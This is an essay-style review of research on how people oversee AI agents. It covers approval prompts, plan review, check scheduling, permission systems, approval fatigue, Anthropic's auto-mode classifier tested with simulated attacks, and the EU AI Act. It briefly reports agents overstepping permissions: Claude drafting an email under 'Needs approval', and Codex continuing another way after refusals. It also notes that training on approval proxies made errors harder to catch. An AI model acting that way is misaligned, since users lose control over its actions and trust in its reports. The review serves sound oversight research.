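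Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, argue that people should take part in an agent's decisions as it makes them, and that better tools for reviewing finished work aren't enough. They built PISTA, an agent for Microsoft Excel that pauses at each significant step to show what it did and why, the formula it used and the data it changed. The user can ask a question, correct that step, or try an alternative without losing the original.

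Sixteen people did one financial task with PISTA and another with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. They completed 53% of the subtasks with PISTA and 50% with the other version. Sessions with PISTA averaged 2.12 identified issues, compared with 1.75 for the other version, but these counts include issues that the software flagged itself, and the paper reports no significance test for the difference. People gave significantly fuller explanations of what PISTA had done than of what the other version had done.

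The reported feelings were much more favourable. Participants felt more in control with PISTA, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result. The researchers also conclude that PISTA helped people catch errors they would have missed in a later review. They base this on what participants said, and did not test whether people could have found the same errors in the finished spreadsheet. One participant trusted PISTA more and so felt less need to check thoroughly. The experiment provides stronger evidence about understanding than about catching errors.

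Before the agent writes any code, the programming tool Aporia asks people yes-or-no questions, such as whether a conference website should hide reviewers' identities from a paper's authors. It keeps the answers in an editable list called the Decision Bank and writes tests for each answer. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) had 14 programmers add one feature to a conference website with Aporia and another with Claude Code.

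Programmers made about three times as many design decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code. Afterwards, without looking at the code, they described the rules their program enforced. Their descriptions were wrong for 4.7% of the rules with Aporia and 12.1% with Claude Code, a significant difference. One person, for example, wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but those users could still open a paper's PDF.

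This result was measured, but it could mean either that the programmers understood their code better or that Aporia followed their instructions more closely. The study didn't ask anyone to approve or reject faulty code. Most participants said they didn't always engage with the tests, and one admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions.

Specific questions did make people think, though. Seven participants voiced doubts about what they had built with Claude Code when a survey asked them to describe it. In the aquarium task, a question about where the family lived would have resolved one of the agent's assumptions before it affected the answer.

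### Approving a plan

Many agents present a whole plan for approval instead of asking about one choice at a time. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this approach with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or paying a credit card bill. Three of the agent's plans were correct and three had flaws. About half the participants could edit the plans. Separately, about half could check and correct each action as the agent carried out the plan.

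The people who couldn't edit the plans predicted success in 87% of their judgements of correct plans and 87% of their judgements of flawed ones, so they couldn't tell the two apart. One flawed plan put two currency trades into a single step. The agent made only one of them, and the task failed every time unless someone had edited the plan. Trusting a flawed plan wasn't always a mistake, however, because another one still produced the right result about three quarters of the time.

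Letting people edit the plans helped a little with the currency trades, where up to 13% of attempts succeeded. But people also made the correct plans worse. When nobody checked the individual actions, the alarm task succeeded 95% of the time with the original plan and 75% when people could edit it.

Checking individual actions clearly helped in only one task, a trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, the task succeeded 23% of the time if they could check each action and 6% if they couldn't. Taking part in either stage also made people less confident about that stage and increased their mental workload.

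The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is long obsolete, and some of the flaws concerned a plan format that participants had only just learned. The results for Japan point to a more general problem, which is that a plan is written before the agent meets any obstacles. A reviewer who approves a plan to look up the aquarium's prices hasn't approved guessing a price that is missing.

People may also rely on the plan when they review the finished work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that some developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, so they didn't have to read all the code.

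### When to ask for confirmation

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied how often an agent should stop to let someone confirm its progress. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets *n* steps in a row right with probability *pⁿ*. At 90% per step, only 35% of ten-step runs contain no error. Someone who checks only at the end may have to search the whole run for the first mistake, then wait while the agent redoes everything after it. Checking every step avoids this but also takes time.

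Their method estimates the total time for each possible position of the next check. This is the sum of:

- the time to make the check;
- the probability that there is no error so far, multiplied by the time to finish from there;
- for each earlier step since the last check, and the current one, the probability that the first error is there, multiplied by the time to find it, correct it, redo the work and finish.

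The software works backwards from the last step and chooses the checks that minimise the total. In an experiment with 48 people and a simulated agent, tasks took an average of 229 seconds with these scheduled checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took with one check at the end. Scheduled checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Most participants (81%) preferred the scheduled checks.

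The experiment measured how quickly people finished, but not how many errors they missed. The method also assumes that people recognise an error whenever they check, and the aquarium study gives good reason to doubt this. In Zhou and colleagues' own preliminary study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

The calculation also includes only time. An agent that is about to delete something permanently should ask first, even if the schedule puts the next check three steps later. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

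### What a trace should add

A list of actions leaves out much of what a reviewer needs. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to know what the agent had assumed, what it had failed to find, and what else it could have done. The table applies these three questions to the aquarium and to the earlier example of the 14 branches.

| Addition | Aquarium tickets | Deleting branches |
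|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The family lives outside Washington | "Old branches" includes those on the shared server |
| Information not found | The youth price, so the agent used an estimate | Whether the branches contain work that exists nowhere else |
| Alternative not taken | Use weekend prices instead of an average | Delete only the branches on the user's own machine |

In the second study, two participants used the assumptions to find errors, and another valued the specification because it showed what the agent could not find. One person complained that citations made people check only along the path the agent had taken. No experiment has tested these additions separately. The combined interface, which included assumptions and marked missing information, did not help people catch more errors.

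Who supplies this information also matters, because an agent can record only what it detects. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a system in which the agent must record important ambiguities, changes to its approach and limits on its results before it reports back. Two participants in the third study worried that a short list of assumptions meant something was missing.

Separate software could look for conflicts between the agent's account and the rest of the trace. In Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study, the most common error was a mismatch between the described action and the actual one. In one case, the list of steps included a click on July 4th, but the screenshot showed July 9th selected. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of failed runs, something contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The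 researchers knew that these runs had failed. Such conflicts would be harder to recognise during a run, and software checking for them would probably raise false alarms.

A reviewer also needs to see the evidence next to the claim it concerns. *HANSEL* (2026) gives the example of a summary that describes a product as meeting every requirement, although the agent never applied the right filters and missed a suitable option. If the web pages and the trace are in separate places, the reviewer has to work out which page supports which step. For the aquarium, the estimated price should appear beside the page where the agent looked for the actual price.

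## What overseers do in practice

In everyday use, people decide for themselves how closely to watch an agent, often with a deadline to meet. Usage data, interviews and surveys can show how people respond, but experiments are better at showing why.

### Approving 97% of prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. The company reported 93% in an earlier post. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

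Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some Bash commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5% of them allow any command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same thing. At some point, 62% of users have turned prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for a Bash command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts turned off. Some of these choices are sensible, for example when the command is harmless or the agent is working in an isolated environment, but the figures don't separate them from reckless ones.

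Anthropic thinks the 97% rate suggests that many users approve by reflex. It may be right, but the rate alone can't show this, because most of the actions are probably safe, as the company acknowledges. If *q* is the share of actions that are bad, and *L* and *U* are the legitimate-approval and unsafe-approval rates, the overall approval rate is

(1 − *q*)*L* + *qU*.

Suppose 2% of actions are bad. A reviewer who approves 99% of the good actions and blocks every bad one has an overall approval rate of 97%. A reviewer who approves 97% of actions at random has the same overall rate, but lets through 97% of the bad ones. Distinguishing the two requires *U*, which ordinary usage data don't reveal. Anthropic's experiment, in which 86% of testers approved a planted dangerous command, is better evidence of carelessness than a high overall approval rate.

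The rejected plans show that users are willing to say no to the agent. They may be responding to the content, since a plan sets out a whole approach and a permission prompt usually shows one command. But a user also sees far fewer plans than commands, and loses little work by rejecting a plan before it starts. Some may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design, and people who ask for plans may already be more careful. To isolate the effect of content, Anthropic would have to show similar users the same action with and without the fuller description.

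In He and colleagues' experiment on everyday tasks, people expected flawed plans to succeed as often as correct ones, so a high rejection rate doesn't show that people are rejecting the flawed ones.

Some users may now supervise agents by interrupting them instead of approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting can stop an agent that is going in the wrong direction, but it may come too late to prevent a deletion.

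### How practitioners say they decide

Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners about their own decisions. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. They found participants through personal contacts and social media, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong views.

In the survey, 73.0% of respondents believed they fully understood what their agents did, but 62.6% sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed. The interviewees were less sure that they understood, and almost half described partial understanding or none. They could usually follow what they saw, such as changed files and final outputs, but not how the agent chose its actions or when it decided to ask.

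Respondents described clear preferences about what to allow:

| Consideration | What respondents said |
|---|---|
| Scope | 81.3% were more likely to allow access with clear limits |
| Risk | 98.1% were more likely to allow read-only access, and 69.2% were less likely to allow deletion |
| Fit with the task | 67.3% were less likely to allow a request that didn't match the task |
| Environment | 82.2% were more likely to allow an action in a controlled or isolated environment |
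| Sensitive access | 61.7% would never allow access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never grant full administrator rights |

Reversibility also mattered. One interviewee relied on backups and Git, which keeps earlier versions of a project, to recover from mistakes. This person preferred to carry out justified deletions by hand. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts say whether the user can undo an action and how.

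Only 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another, who had three hours to deliver some work, didn't intend to read anything.

Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. Some proposed permission systems learn from a user's past answers. If the user gave those answers while tired or rushed, the system would learn to allow actions that nobody had considered.

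A refusal can be just as ambiguous. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusals. An agent denied access to a password file, for instance, could look for the same password elsewhere. Salerno and colleagues want users to be able to rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. One way to do this is to type a reason with a "no" in Claude Code, provided the agent interprets the reason correctly.

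### Shortcuts when reviewing an agent's work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports on interviews held in mid-2025 with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits for agents in advance, planned the work with them and reviewed the results. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, probably because they had given it small tasks that it finished quickly.

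The developers found the results hard to review because they hadn't written the code. When they asked an agent to fix something, they felt they had to check everything again in case the agent had also changed other parts. To save time, they used four shortcuts.

Developers treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. They also treated passing tests as proof that code was correct, although the experiments on code review include wrong programs that passed all their tests. They skimmed the output and the agent's summary for anything odd, which works only if the problem is visible there.

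The fourth shortcut was to trust the agent in areas the developers didn't know. One developer read every line of a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, decided the code "looked legit", and shipped it. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed, although both could make the same mistake.

The researchers see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can follow everything an agent does. Some developers still read every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, and checked less closely only for prototypes. The study is small, covers early users at well-resourced companies, and can't be used to estimate how often the shortcuts let errors through. Agents now take on longer tasks, which makes a full review harder.

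### What permission systems show and hide

The prompts themselves limit how well people can decide. When Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents, they checked whether each one followed the permissions a user had set:

| Agent | What the user could control | What was missing or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval", Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking |
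| Claude Cowork, for desktop tasks | Access to a folder and deletion within it | A notice implied that permission to delete would end with the task, but the old session kept it when reopened |
| ChatGPT in chat mode | Every action that needed permission | No way to approve an action in advance |
| ChatGPT in agent mode, which uses a remote browser | Nothing | ChatGPT could open Gmail there without asking |
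| Codex | Each request, or automatic review for the session | No way to use automatic review for some tools but not others |

Michael and Roesner reproduced the email draft problem at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. Claude said it had inferred permission from the user's request. That inference may have been reasonable for a draft, but someone who selects "Needs approval" will probably assume that Claude hasn't taken an action if no approval prompt appeared.

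They also surveyed 21 permission systems, mostly from academic research. Twelve tried to reduce the work of setting permissions, for example by letting users write rules in ordinary language or predicting what they would want. Only three relied on the user to judge actions as they came up, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. None combined low effort for the user with precisely defined rules and predictable enforcement.

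The survey classifies how people set permissions and how software enforces them. It doesn't assess whether a prompt contains enough evidence for a good decision. A system could enforce every answer perfectly and still request approval for `npm test` without showing the script that command runs.

### Should people approve routine actions at all?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. It builds on the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, but still has to step in when something unusual goes wrong.

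Users have to get a job done while judging a fast stream of an agent's actions. Approving one action after another becomes tedious, so they pay less attention. They may also lose, or never acquire, the skills needed to recognise a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may train or evaluate agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, agents could learn to produce more of it, which would make careless approval even easier.

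The evidence for approval fatigue is good, and includes the older research on habituation. There is less evidence that approving agents' actions destroys skill, because the studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite mostly concern other uses of AI, such as writing essays. The feedback loop is a prediction, but a plausible one, because Wen and colleagues found that training a model on stand-ins for human approval made its errors harder for people to catch.

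Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations would not be enough, because explanations can be wrong, can increase misplaced trust, and need attention that a tired overseer lacks. The experiments support this for an AI's arguments in favour of its own answer, but less so for facts about an action's effects, which have improved decisions. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that overseers could record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, review related actions together, take breaks, or regularly do the task without AI.

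Organisations could also plant known errors to see whether overseers catch them. This would show the unsafe-approval rate during ordinary work, which the 97% figure can't show. It would also give overseers a reason to keep looking when real problems are rare. However, Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use the results to monitor and judge employees.

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue by having a software classifier handle routine approvals. It made this feature, auto mode, the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user.

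Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged. It looked for serious harm, on the scale of deleting rows from a working company database, that the user hadn't explicitly requested. A model found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different work in each, so the gap doesn't show how much harm auto mode prevented.

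Auto mode also improved when Anthropic gave the classifier more facts. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted simulated attacks into real coding sessions to find ones the classifier missed. In response, Anthropic mainly gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and what unsaved changes it contains, along with rules for handling data. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the old version missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version caught. Anthropic doesn't say whether the improved classifier also blocked more harmless actions. A person asked to approve a command that discards unsaved work would also benefit from seeing these facts.

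Anthropic doesn't recommend automatic review for everything. In its earlier post, the company conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The two positions overlap, because Mitchell and colleagues also want software to check whatever doesn't need human judgement. It is still unclear how well people will handle the few decisions left to them. In Yan's experiment, people were no more careful when a model had filtered their prompts, but the experiment was a short simulation, so it can't show how people behave after months of seeing hardly any prompts.

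### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand a system's abilities and limits, monitor it for faults, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware that people tend to over-rely on such output. Overseers must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products.

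Article 14 doesn't say what a request for approval must contain. Technical standards could add detail, but most were still unfinished in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Awareness of over-reliance is a weak safeguard by itself, since the doctors in Pakistan followed planted errors despite their training in evaluating AI. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause over-reliance.

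### What people ask for and what helps them

Practitioners' requests match the experiments only in part. The percentages below come from the survey by Salerno and colleagues.

| What people want | What experiments found |
|---|---|
| To see what the agent accessed (45.8%) | In the invoice study, people approved fewer unsafe actions when the prompt included the agent's earlier steps and the user's restriction |
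| A lasting record of its activity (57.9%) | A better interface for an agent's trace didn't help people catch more wrong answers |
| Finer control over permissions (56.1%) | In Yan's simulated day, people who set standing rules let more unrequested actions through |

The first request has the best support, because the file's origin made the email to the auditor unacceptable. A lasting record may still help people investigate an incident or repair the damage. Yan's rules covered four broad categories, so the result doesn't rule out narrower controls, such as limiting an agent to one folder, which software can enforce without human review.

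People also ask for insight into how an AI decides. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) identified this need, among others, in workshops where psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They preferred approaches such as learning the AI's strengths and weaknesses so they could look for likely errors, or concentrating on borderline cases.

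The experiments give more support for telling people where an AI tends to fail than for showing them its reasons for an answer. Of the practitioners surveyed, 42.1% sometimes skip or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information.

People's stated limits are also stricter than many of the decisions researchers have observed. Most of the practitioners said they were less likely to allow a request that didn't fit the task, and 58.9% said they would never let an agent access email or other personal information. But in Yan's experiment, many people let the assistant read private messages that the task didn't require. The messages weren't their own, but some participants also approved kinds of action they had earlier said they would never allow.
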